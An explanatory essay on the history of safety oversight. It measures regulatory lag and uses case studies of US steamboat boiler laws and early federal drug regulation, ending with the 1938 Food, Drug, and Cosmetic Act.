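# Whether Safety Institutions Came Before or After Technologies Scaled: The Historical Evidence

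## How to tell whether oversight came before or after a technology spread

Most technologies that can kill people on a large scale now have an official body responsible for their safety. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines companies may sell. Here, a safety institution means a standing body with staff and a mandate to reduce the harm a technology does. Governments set up most of them, but scientists and companies have founded some.

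Safety institutions have arrived at different points in a technology's spread. American steamboats exploded for decades before federal inspectors could do much about it. Researchers using recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, had to follow rules before anyone had a product to sell. Social media had billions of users before most governments wrote rules for it. Scholars disagree about whether late oversight is typical, why it happens, and whether earlier oversight would have saved lives or held back something useful. The disagreement matters now because governments are deciding how to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence models.

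Looking up the dates does not settle it, because the answer depends on which dates one looks up.

### Four dates

A technology's first demonstration, first commercial use, mass use and first binding oversight can be decades apart. The first demonstration is when somebody shows that the technology works, first commercial use is when somebody pays for it, and mass use is when ordinary people have it in large numbers. First binding oversight is the year in which rules backed by a penalty, a licence or a loss of funding take effect, with someone assigned to enforce them.

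Whether oversight came before or after a technology depends on which date in the technology's history is used for comparison, and those dates can be years apart. For the personal computer, *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007), a study of 30 products sold in the United States, traces the idea to the 1950s and the technical means to the 1960s. The first commercial machine appeared in 1974, and sales took off in 1982, rising almost fourfold in a year to more than 3 million units. A hypothetical computer safety law passed in 1980 would have come more than a decade after the machine became possible, six years after the first sale, and two years before sales took off.

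Even the date of first sale can be uncertain. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, put the launch of the microwave oven in 1955, while Bayus and colleagues start the home microwave's introductory period in 1970. They differ partly because Kohli and colleagues count a product as launched only when substantial sales data begin, which is a sensible rule but not the only one. Their 32 household products launched an average of 8.3 years after the last pre-launch patent. The 28 whose sales had already peaked took another 19.6 years on average to reach that peak. The dishwasher, invented in 1889 and on the market in 1912, took another 49 years to reach its peak.

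Some technologies have no clear starting date. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson lists artificial intelligence among the names that cover many different activities. The date of AI's first sale would depend on whether one counted a chess program, a spam filter or a chatbot.

### Regulatory lag and scale at oversight

Two measures turn these dates into something comparable across cases.

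Regulatory lag = year of first binding oversight − year of first commercial use

Scale at oversight = use in the year binding oversight began ÷ use in a stated later peak year

The ratio in the second formula is based on what Bayus and colleagues call sales penetration, a year's unit sales divided by the highest annual sales on record. Here the numerator and denominator can be counts of users, passenger-miles or anything else, as long as both count the same thing.

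Two invented technologies show why both measures are necessary.

| | Air taxi | Home gene kit |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 2000 | 2000 |
| First binding oversight | 2012 | 2004 |
| Use in that year | 3 million trips | 30 million kits |
| Use in the peak year | 60 million trips | 50 million kits |
| Regulatory lag | 12 years | 4 years |
| Scale at oversight | 5% | 60% |

Oversight that is slow to arrive may still be early if the technology also spreads slowly. Regulators took three times as long to act on air taxis as on gene kits, but the air taxi industry was still tiny when they acted, while gene kits were already in millions of homes.

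Lag can be negative, when rules exist before the first sale. Scale at oversight is harder to measure, because nobody knows the peak of a technology that is still growing. When the air taxi's record stood at 6 million trips, oversight would have seemed to begin at 50% of peak. Later growth to 60 million trips lowers that figure to 5%. For any technology still spreading, scale at oversight is therefore an upper bound that will fall as use grows.

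### What counts as binding

Many oversight bodies publish principles but have no power to enforce them. *How the State Built This AI Moment* (Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, The New Atlantis, 2023) describes several, including the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. At least 26 of the group's 52 members had ties to large technology companies, and in 2020 it produced a checklist that firms could use to assess themselves. A company that ignored the checklist broke no law. Such a body may still do good by spreading knowledge or drafting what later becomes a statute, but its founding date is not the date binding oversight began.

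Self-regulation can become binding without legislation. For example, a research funder can adopt scientists' own rules and withdraw grants from laboratories that break them.

Statutes have the opposite weakness, since a law can exist for years with little effect. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), the EU's AI Act applies generally from August 2026, but core duties start in December 2027 for many high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others. This one law therefore gives at least three possible dates for the start of oversight. Liu considers a lag over only when something substantive happens, such as a change in an enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory review or the delivery of funded support. Statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This test is looser than requiring binding oversight, because a review can end without a rule.

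Enforcement also depends on the public. Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, points out that officials struggle to enforce a rule when people who break it feel no guilt and meet no disapproval. A ban on something that millions of people do at home without guilt may change very little, even if it has a start date, an agency to enforce it and a fine. When a rule is enacted in one year and really enforced only in a later one, a careful account gives both years.

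### Lag and delay

Lag is the time when people use a technology that no binding rule covers. Delay is the time when a technology is ready but people are still waiting for permission to use it. Both are gaps between a technology and its regulator's decision, and writers often confuse them.

Premarket approval, which bars the sale of a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it, removes lag but can create delay. Kohli and colleagues list legally required testing of prescription drugs among the reasons a finished product may sit unsold. Suppose a drug is ready in 2000 and the regulator, already in place, allows its sale in 2006 after trials. The regulatory lag is zero or less, and the delay is six years. Harm to users during a lag tends to leave wreckage, patients or lawsuits behind, whereas people who would have benefited from a delayed product rarely know they were harmed. One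 product can have both lag and delay if a company waits years for permission to sell a drug for one illness and doctors then prescribe it for another that the regulator never examined.

A long lag is not necessarily a failure. Gervais argues that regulators should often hold back from technologies he calls inchoate, meaning far from fully developed and likely to evolve in unplanned ways, because regulation is more likely to fail when a technology is less settled. His argument is relevant to judging whether a lag was a mistake, but it doesn't change how long the lag was.

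### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why oversight comes late is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that people can change a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time they do, control has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

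*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs the reasoning using Collingridge's own example of the car. In 1908 designers could have altered the car easily, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, leaded petrol or the effect on social life. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had come to depend on it. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment. Industries also gain money and political allies as they grow, which makes change even harder. Sales figures fit his choice of 1908, the year in which Bayus and colleagues end the car's introductory period. Sales over the preceding 18 years had averaged 0.3% of their later peak.

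Because prediction fails, Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. For example, it is easier to change course with many small power stations than with a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

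Croy finds a flaw in Collingridge's advice to keep technologies corrigible. Corrigibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have known how much to spend on monitoring it. If early ignorance is as deep as Collingridge maintained, his advice cannot guide anyone, and if it is shallower, some prediction is possible. Croy prefers the second view, that knowledge comes by degrees. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908.

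Parson reaches a similar conclusion from the decades after the book. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. Chemists can work out what an engine's exhaust will contain, for example, without having seen that engine. He finds that regulation of familiar pollutants lagged and then caught up. He also counts civilian nuclear power as a success in controlling accident risk, although Collingridge had treated it as the strongest example of the dilemma. On this reading, the tension between knowledge and control is real, but its severity varies widely between cases.

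### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology moves faster than governance and regulation. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it this way in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The name comes from the university's "Pacing Project", which led to the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011).

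Marchant argues that science and technology are speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. As evidence of the speedup, he points to exponential growth in computing power and in the reading and writing of DNA. One of his examples of the slowdown is American air quality law. Congress tied the targets for polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that a slow rule can rest on assumptions that are out of date by the time it takes effect.

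The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Faster legislation would not solve the dilemma, because in a technology's early years parliaments do not know what to prohibit. Better forecasting and reversible designs would help more. The pacing problem is that legislatures take years to act even when the harms are obvious from the start, so it calls for quicker procedures. According to the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, lawyers who ignore a technology until shortly before its release may also delay that release while they learn about it.

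Writers on AI now use the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma together. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents the pacing problem as making the dilemma worse, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) takes the question of when to act from Collingridge.

### The objection that law was there all along

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma both picture technology as running ahead on its own. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) notes that this has an air of determinism, since it implies that society and governments offer little resistance. Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, calls this picture the law-lag narrative and rejects it. The abstract for her November 2025 lectures at Oxford, in University of Oxford's *Clarendon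 Law Lectures 2025-26*, says the idea of law as a follower "profoundly misrepresents" how law, science and technology relate.

Doezema and Frahm support this argument with examples of government support for technology. Governments paid for much of the early work on nuclear energy and the internet. In May 2023, while politicians were complaining that AI had caught them off guard, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Canada and France had national AI strategies, and Britain offered tax breaks. Gene editing has a similar history. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut observe that American law requires publicly funded discoveries with economic potential to be commercialized, so legal choices were steering the technology before anyone debated its safety.

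The objection seriously weakens the usual explanation of lag, because a state that finances a technology is not struggling to keep up with it and could have attached safety conditions to the money. It also exposes a flaw in the lag formula, which starts counting at first commercial use. Governments ran nuclear reactors for years before anyone sold electricity from one, so the formula misses the period when the state was both operator and overseer. But funding a technology does not by itself give a state the power to stop a dangerous version of it. A research grant, for example, gives no inspector the right to withdraw a product. The dates of binding oversight therefore still hold, though "no binding oversight" never meant "no law".

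### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories are useful for establishing the order of events and people's motives. Letters, hearings and accident reports can show that a law followed a particular explosion and who lobbied against it, but not what would have happened without the law. Historians also have more material to work with when something went badly wrong, so disasters are overrepresented among the cases.

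Statistical studies can distinguish a pattern from an anecdote if they can separate the causes involved. Earlier research on new products had found that falling prices make sales take off sooner, and firms were advised to cut prices. Bayus and colleagues modelled prices and the entry of new firms together, found that rapid price cuts discourage entry, and concluded that cutting too fast may delay the takeoff. Causes are also hard to separate in studies of oversight, because accidents lead to laws, and laws then change both the number of accidents and how many get reported. Samples can be a problem too. Kohli and colleagues studied only products that succeeded, and they acknowledge errors in their dates for invention and launch.

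Comparing a handful of technologies can reveal conditions that the well-managed ones share, but it cannot prove that those conditions caused the good outcomes. A good outcome may not even mean good management, as Parson says of recombinant DNA. Scientists paused, assessed the danger and went ahead under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, which could be due to either competent oversight or luck.

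Economic models derive conclusions from stated assumptions, for example about how long a regulator should wait when a harm is uncertain and hard to reverse. They can show that an argument is consistent, or that it depends on one number nobody has measured. Fitting past data is a weak test of these models. The Bass model, the standard equation for how a product spreads, fits past sales curves very well, but Kohli and colleagues call it fairly unreliable for prediction until several years of sales data are available.

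Observing current events gives the most recent dates but the least evidence of whether oversight works. An observer can record that an agency opened, how many people it hired and what powers it has, but can't yet tell whether it prevents accidents, because an agency founded this year has no accident record to compare.

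## Steamboats: three laws and a record of explosions

Steamboats were the first American industry the federal government regulated for safety. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives yearly estimates of traffic and explosions on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) from 1825 to 1860. From these estimates, we can work out how late the rules came and whether they helped.

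Commercial steamboat service began in 1807, when Robert Fulton ran boats on the Hudson River, and reached the Mississippi in the winter of 1811–12 (White 2019, *Blood and Steam*). Within twenty years the river towns depended on steamboats for goods and news. Boilers sometimes burst, usually at or near a dock, where the crew kept the fires going while the pumps that fed water to the boilers were stopped.

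The usual story has three disasters, each with its law.

| Disaster | Law | Time between | What the law added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, 25 April 1838 | 7 July 1838 | 73 days | Periodic inspection, heavier liability |
| *Henry Clay*, 28 July 1852 | 30 August 1852 | 33 days | Salaried inspectors, pressure tests, licences |
| *Sultana*, 27 April 1865 | 28 February 1871 | Nearly 6 years | A single head for the inspectors |

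The first two gaps make Congress look quick. It had been considering steamboat bills since 1824.

### Explosions, experiments and failed bills

In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill followed but failed in the House. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. This time the House asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury gave the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, a budget of $1,500 to find out why boilers burst. Historians regard the payment as the first federal grant for scientific research.

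Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work from 1831 to 1836, and his team blew up boilers in a quarry. Many engineers believed that water inside a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. The experiments disproved both ideas; adding water lowered the pressure. They also showed that a boiler could burst violently without a sudden rise in pressure. Bache sent Congress a draft bill that would have set a minimum thickness for boiler plates and required inspectors to test boilers at three times their working pressure.

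By 1836, Congress knew the harm, much of the cause and a workable remedy. It also had a model in France, which had regulated boilers since 1823 and whose rules the Institute's journal had printed in translation. Mashaw (2008), a scholar of administrative law, judges that even the American law of 1852 was technically less sophisticated than the French rules. The early ignorance in the Collingridge dilemma may explain inaction in the 1810s, but it doesn't explain the sixteen years between Bache's report and the 1852 law.

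The process that led to the 1838 law began before the *Moselle* disaster. The Senate had already passed a bill early that year, at President Van Buren's urging, when all four of the boat's boilers exploded as she left Cincinnati. The disaster prompted the House to act. Brockmann quotes an observer in Washington who, on hearing that the steamer *Pulaski* had sunk with most of those aboard, recalled both the *Moselle* and the *Home*, lost the previous October. Nobody knows exactly how many died on the *Moselle*. White gives 81 deaths, Langlois and colleagues give 151, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 117 survivors from more than 300 people aboard.

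The 1852 law also took years to develop, although it passed 33 days after the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson, killing at least 70 people. The fire is a good example of a triggering disaster, a visible accident after which a law passes quickly, but people had been drafting the law for twelve years. In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported on amending the 1838 law, and Mashaw finds many of the 1852 law's technical provisions in the committee's recommendations. Steamboat engineers in Cincinnati petitioned for licensing in 1844.

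### Why the 1838 inspections failed

The 1838 Act required an inspection of each boat every year and of its boilers every six months. The owner asked a federal district judge to appoint an inspector, then paid that inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers. The statute did not define a competent inspector or a safe boiler, and the inspector certified only that the boilers were fit for use. Even an honest and careful inspector could not learn much, because looking at a boiler does not show how much pressure it will hold.

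In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents asked customs collectors and others how the system was working. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and engines, so a captain could pick the inspector least able to judge his boat's defects. A boat that passed through many districts could also get its certificate in the most lenient one, and inspectors competed for the fees.

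The penalties worked no better. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence killed someone could face a manslaughter charge, and an explosion counted as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit. But juries would not convict men of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness, and many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Federal prosecutors brought 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions, but in six of those the defendant later escaped all or part of the penalty.

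Some of the rules were mistaken. Congress had required boats to connect the rudder to the wheel with iron rods or chains instead of hemp rope, which could burn or break. Boats with the iron gear steered so badly that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

### What the 1852 law added

The new law replaced an inspector's opinion of a boiler with a test. Each year inspectors filled the boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. This hydrostatic test is fairly safe because water barely compresses, so a weak boiler splits instead of exploding. For a standard new high-pressure boiler, 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates, Congress set a test pressure of 165 pounds per square inch and a working limit of 110. Other provisions covered fire safety, including pumps, fireproof lifeboats and an 18-inch gap between hot metal and anything that could burn.

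Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke. The inspectors received fixed salaries, and the fees went to the Treasury. One local inspector examined hulls and another examined boilers. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee them. The supervising inspectors met at least once a year, heard appeals and wrote rules for the whole country. No district could relax a repair order from another, so owners could no longer look elsewhere for a more lenient inspector. In 1856 the service inspected 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

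Mashaw thinks the administrative changes mattered more than the engineering ones. Congress had, after all, halved the test pressure Bache recommended, apparently without evidence. Mashaw's argument is plausible, but the salaries, licences and pressure tests all began on 1 January 1853, and no available data can separate their effects.

The law exempted ferries and tugs. An engineer who had worked for its passage explained in *The New Steamboat Law* (Scientific American, August 1853) that the bill could not have passed the House with them in it, given the opposition of "Mr. Vanderbilt and others". Officials also backed a poor device, the Evans safety guard, which warned of an unsafe boiler. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that the Treasury had put the guards on hundreds of boats by 1855, but working engineers called them a nuisance, and their resistance ended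 the programme by the early 1860s.

### The *Sultana*, and the age of the inspection service

The worst disaster came twelve years after the strong 1852 law took effect. The *Sultana* was carrying about 2,300 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, when a boiler exploded near Memphis. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* puts the deaths above 1,500, and other estimates exceed 1,700. The boat had a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers. The failure was in enforcement, because inspectors already had authority over boilers and certified how many passengers a boat could carry on long trips. Congress took almost six years to act, so the deadliest of the three accidents did not trigger the next law.

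The Steamboat Inspection Service had staff and a mandate from 1852 but no single head until 1871, and some accounts date it from the 1871 Act. The National Archives' *Records of the Bureau of Marine Inspection and Navigation* states that the 1852 Act formally established the Service and that the 1871 Act authorized a Supervising Inspector General for it. The later codified law, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, fits this account, since it has the new official preside over meetings of the board of supervising inspectors, which had been meeting since October 1852.

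### How far steamboats had spread

Passenger traffic on the western rivers grew from 30.6 million passenger-miles in 1825 to a peak of 1,976 million in 1857. Scale at oversight is the traffic in the year of each law divided by the 1857 peak.

| Rules counted | Passenger-miles that year | Scale at oversight | Regulatory lag from 1807 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's inspection law, 1826 | 46 million | 2% | 19 years |
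| Federal Act of 1838 | 385 million | 20% | 31 years |
| Federal Act of 1852 | 1,420 million | 72% | 45 years |
| The 1852 Act in force, 1853 | 1,608 million | 81% | 46 years |

Alabama's law is a weak candidate for the start of binding oversight, because a state could not effectively regulate boats that crossed its borders. The 1838 Act meets the definition on paper, since it had a $500 fine and inspectors. If oversight is dated from that act, it came fairly early. But inspectors could not actually keep a dangerous boat off the river until 1853, when traffic had already reached four fifths of its peak. The traffic estimates stop in 1860, and a busier year after that would lower all four percentages.

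### Whether the laws reduced explosions

Langlois and colleagues took their counts of explosions from David Denault's 1993 doctoral thesis, which corrected newspaper reports against directories of lost vessels. They divided the counts by person-miles, counting passengers and crew, and fitted this equation to the 36 years from 1825 to 1860:

log(explosions per million person-miles) = constant + a × time + b × log(average age of the fleet) + c × log(average load of people) + d × (1 in the years 1853–1860, otherwise 0)

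The last term measures any drop after the 1852 law that the other terms do not explain. Its coefficient is −1.049 and the equation is in logarithms, so explosions ran at e^(−1.049), or 35%, of the rate the other terms would predict, a drop of about 65%. The t-statistic of −3.37 implies a plausible range for that drop of roughly a third to four fifths. The same equation for deaths gives a larger drop, about 83%, but explains only 43% of the variation, against 88% for explosions. A second model, designed for counts of events, also shows significant drops in explosions and deaths.

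They tried a similar term for 1838, but it was never significant and they did not print the estimate. A reader can't tell whether the first law did nothing or the data are too thin to detect a small effect. The history of the fees and the 18 prosecutions makes it quite believable that the law did nothing.

The drop also came at about the right time. It disappeared when they moved the break to 1848 or 1850, and was weaker when they moved it to 1854 or 1856. They then used the pattern before the law to project how many explosions there would have been without it. The table gives the rates per billion person-miles.

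| Year | Projected without the law | Actual | Actual below projected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 77% |
| 1854 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 41% |
| 1855 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 61% |
| 1856 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 80% |
| 1857 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 1858 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 68% |
| 1859 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 48% |
| 1860 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 42% |

Over the eight years the actual rate averaged 63% below the projection. The gap narrowed from 80% in 1856 to 42% in 1860, because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate rose slowly. On these numbers, the law brought forward an improvement the industry would probably have made later. Even the rate projected for 1860 was above the actual rate in 1853, so the law brought the improvement forward by at least seven years.

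In 1857 the supervising inspectors made a cruder comparison, between 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw distrusts the earlier number because it came from newspapers, which by the late 1850s were reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the local inspectors. Denault's corrected data still show a large fall. Multiplying the death rates by the mileage gives 899 deaths from explosions in 1848–1852 and 232 in 1853–1857, while traffic grew by about half.

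All of this rests on a small and rough base. The paper is a 1994 first draft, and Mashaw was still citing it as unpublished in 2008. Only eight of its 36 observations come after the law took effect. One of its tests, the Chow test, asks whether separate equations for the years before and after the law fit much better than a single equation for the whole period. The draft reports a test statistic of 5.31, but it gets there by subtracting a sum of squares, 0.50, that it should have added. The corrected calculation is

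F = [(7.94 − 5.11) ÷ 4] ÷ [5.11 ÷ 28] ≈ 3.9

This is still above the critical value of 2.71, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. A harder problem is that several safety improvements were spreading just before 1852. The most important was the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads came into use at about the same time. The equation has no term for any of them, so some of the 65% may be due to the pump.

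### A falling rate and a rising count

The draft's title responds to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), an article by the historian John G. Burke. In Burke's account, Americans trusted owners' self-interest to keep passengers safe until steamboat explosions proved them wrong. Public outcry and the work of scientists and engineers slowly won acceptance for federal regulation.

Langlois and colleagues dispute that the unregulated system was failing. Explosions per million person-miles fell 80% before the 1852 law, from an average of 0.044 in 1825–1829 to 0.009 in 1847–1851. They attribute the fall to many small improvements by boilermakers and engineers, and perhaps to a shift towards fewer owners per boat, which would give each owner more reason to supervise the crew. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. They don't test that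 suggestion in their equations, and the Franklin Institute's report had a print run of only 500 copies before the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in 1849.

Yet the number of explosions rose from 17 in the earlier five-year period to 68 in the later one, because traffic grew faster than safety improved. Newspapers reported explosions rather than explosion rates, so a passenger in 1850 would have read about far more disasters than one in 1825, despite being much safer.

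The evidence for Burke's claim about ideology is weaker. Mashaw re-examined Burke's evidence that Americans thought such regulation unconstitutional and found little to support it, since the question hardly came up in Congress in 1838 or 1852. Owners objected to the rules, but in 1852 western owners also lobbied for the government to take over paying the inspectors. White argues that the laws came from fear of sudden, random death, not from any change in American ideals. That would also explain why Congress acted when it did, even though the danger per mile had been falling for a quarter of a century.

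## Medicines: laws passed after poisonings

Steamboat inspectors examined boats that were already carrying passengers, but Congress eventually barred companies from selling a new drug until officials had reviewed it. Congress took four laws and sixty years to reach that point, and three of the laws followed products that killed or maimed children.

| Law | Harm before it | Power the government gained | What it still lacked |
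|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics law, 1902 | 22 children dead from contaminated antitoxin and vaccine | Licensing of vaccine and serum makers | Any control over other drugs |
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Press exposés, with no agreed death toll | Seizure and prosecution over impure or mislabelled goods | Power over a dangerous drug with an honest label |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | More than 100 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide | Safety review of new drugs before sale | Proof that a drug works; control of human trials |
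| Drug Amendments, 1962 | At least 10,000 children malformed by thalidomide, nearly all abroad | Proof of effectiveness; control of human trials | A time limit on reviews |

Medicines have no identifiable first sale, but Americans were buying branded remedies in the eighteenth century. Regulation of medicines as a whole therefore lagged their sale by well over a hundred years. In the early 1900s these "patent medicines" brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Keith Whittington's Reason Foundation review of political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

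Safety review began in 1938, which was very late for the old remedies but before the boom in modern drugs. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, with a postwar peak of 63 in 1959. A new chemical entity is a drug containing a single formula that nobody has marketed before.

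### Licences for vaccines, labels for everything else

In 1901 thirteen children in St Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them contaminated diphtheria antitoxin, and nine died in Camden, New Jersey, after smallpox vaccinations. The next year Congress passed the biologics law, which required makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins to have a federal licence but did not cover pills, tonics or syrups. *History of Federal Regulation*, a chronology by critics of the FDA, traces premarket approval to this law.

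Journalists did more than any one accident to bring about the 1906 Act. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted readers with its account of meatpacking, and magazines campaigned hard for a law. The Act let the government seize adulterated or misbranded food and drugs and prosecute the sellers. Makers also had to list on a medicine's label the amounts of certain ingredients, such as alcohol and opiates.

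Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials could not stop the distribution of even a lethal drug if it met its own standard of potency and carried no false label. David Cavers, a legal scholar who advised the officials who drafted the Act's replacement, explains this in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Officials also struggled to act against false labels. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding did not cover claims to cure disease. Congress amended the Act in 1912 to cover them, but prosecutors had to prove that the claims were fraudulent as well as false. A jury acquitted the maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics who needed insulin. The government spent ten years and $75,000 removing a claim to cure tuberculosis from the label of a product that began as a horse liniment.

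Doctors tried to regulate medicines themselves. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council to evaluate them. The council gave a seal of approval to drugs it judged safe and effective, and barred advertisements for those it judged unsafe from the association's journal. This worked only on companies that wanted doctors' business, because patent medicine makers could advertise to the public in newspapers.

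Buyers could not easily protect themselves, since someone who recovers after taking a tonic doesn't know whether the tonic helped. The economic historian Marc Law gives this as a reason to doubt that competition alone would drive bad medicines off the market. He also notes a rival tradition in economics, which holds that established firms seek regulation to keep competitors out.

### Five years without a new law

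In March 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, had a group of officials and lawyers start drafting a replacement for the 1906 Act. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced their bill on 12 June, though he later admitted that he hadn't read all of it.

Nearly every interest group in the country disliked some part of the bill. Patent medicine makers wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize the same product in many places at once. Magazine publishers feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide sprays, wanted courts to be able to overrule the department's limits on poison. Each House member had food or drug businesses in his district. Newspapers mostly ignored the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, when it reported a disturbance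 in the Senate gallery.

The FDA, which could not legally spend money on lobbying, assembled an exhibition of products it had no good way to stop. A reporter called it the Chamber of Horrors. It included an eyelash dye that had blinded women and a radium tonic that had killed people who drank it. Women's groups provided most of the organized support.

The bill still came close to passing more than once. The Senate approved it in May 1935 and the House approved its own version in June 1936, but the chambers disagreed about who should police advertising. The Federal Trade Commission already had that job and lobbied to keep it. The House voted 190 to 70 to leave it with the Commission, and the bill failed that session. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House had not taken it up by the autumn.

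None of these bills would have required a company to get approval before selling a drug. The 1933 bill would have let officials act against a drug that was dangerous when taken as the label directed, but only once it was on sale. The drafters had instructions to keep to the FDA's existing role of finding violations and taking them to court. Cavers thought a licensing system would have protected the public far better, but that Congress would not have accepted it. He also doubted anyone yet knew how to run one.

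### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's own magazine, recounts the history of the liquid version. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and the law didn't require it. Published studies had already linked the solvent to kidney damage.

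Massengill sent out 633 shipments of the elixir, starting in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa told the AMA about several deaths. The FDA learned of them three days later and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining elixir. Massengill had already asked for the product back without mentioning that it could kill, and the FDA made the company send a stronger warning. Some doctors hid that they had prescribed the elixir. In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle on a patient's grave, where the family had left his medicines according to custom.

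Counts of the dead vary. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, gives at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. An FDA chronology, *Time Line*, gives 107. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 71 adults and 34 children, a total of 105, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) also gives 105.

Inspectors recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons the company had made. Patients had therefore drunk less than six gallons, about 2.4% of the total. At the same number of deaths per gallon, the full 240 gallons would have killed more than 4,000 people.

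The FDA had weak legal grounds for this search. Selling an untested poison was not an offence, but officials could seize the product as misbranded because "elixir" meant a solution in alcohol and it contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", they would have had no case.

### What the deaths changed in the bill

Copeland introduced a separate bill during the short congressional session at the end of 1937. It barred from interstate commerce any drug not generally recognized as safe, unless the Secretary of Agriculture had found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version, which the House committee added to the main bill.

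| Issue | Senate bill, March 1937 | Act, June 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug already on sale and dangerous as labelled | Officials may act against it | Officials may act against it |
| New drug not yet on sale | No review | Company must apply with safety evidence |
| Drug advertising | FDA has a role | Federal Trade Commission alone |

An application had to include reports of safety investigations, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how the company made it, samples and the proposed label. The Secretary could refuse it if the tests were inadequate or showed the drug was dangerous, if the manufacturing was unreliable, or if there was too little information to judge. If he did nothing for 60 days, a period he could extend to 180, the company could start selling. Most of the Act took effect a year after Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, but the new-drug section applied at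 once.

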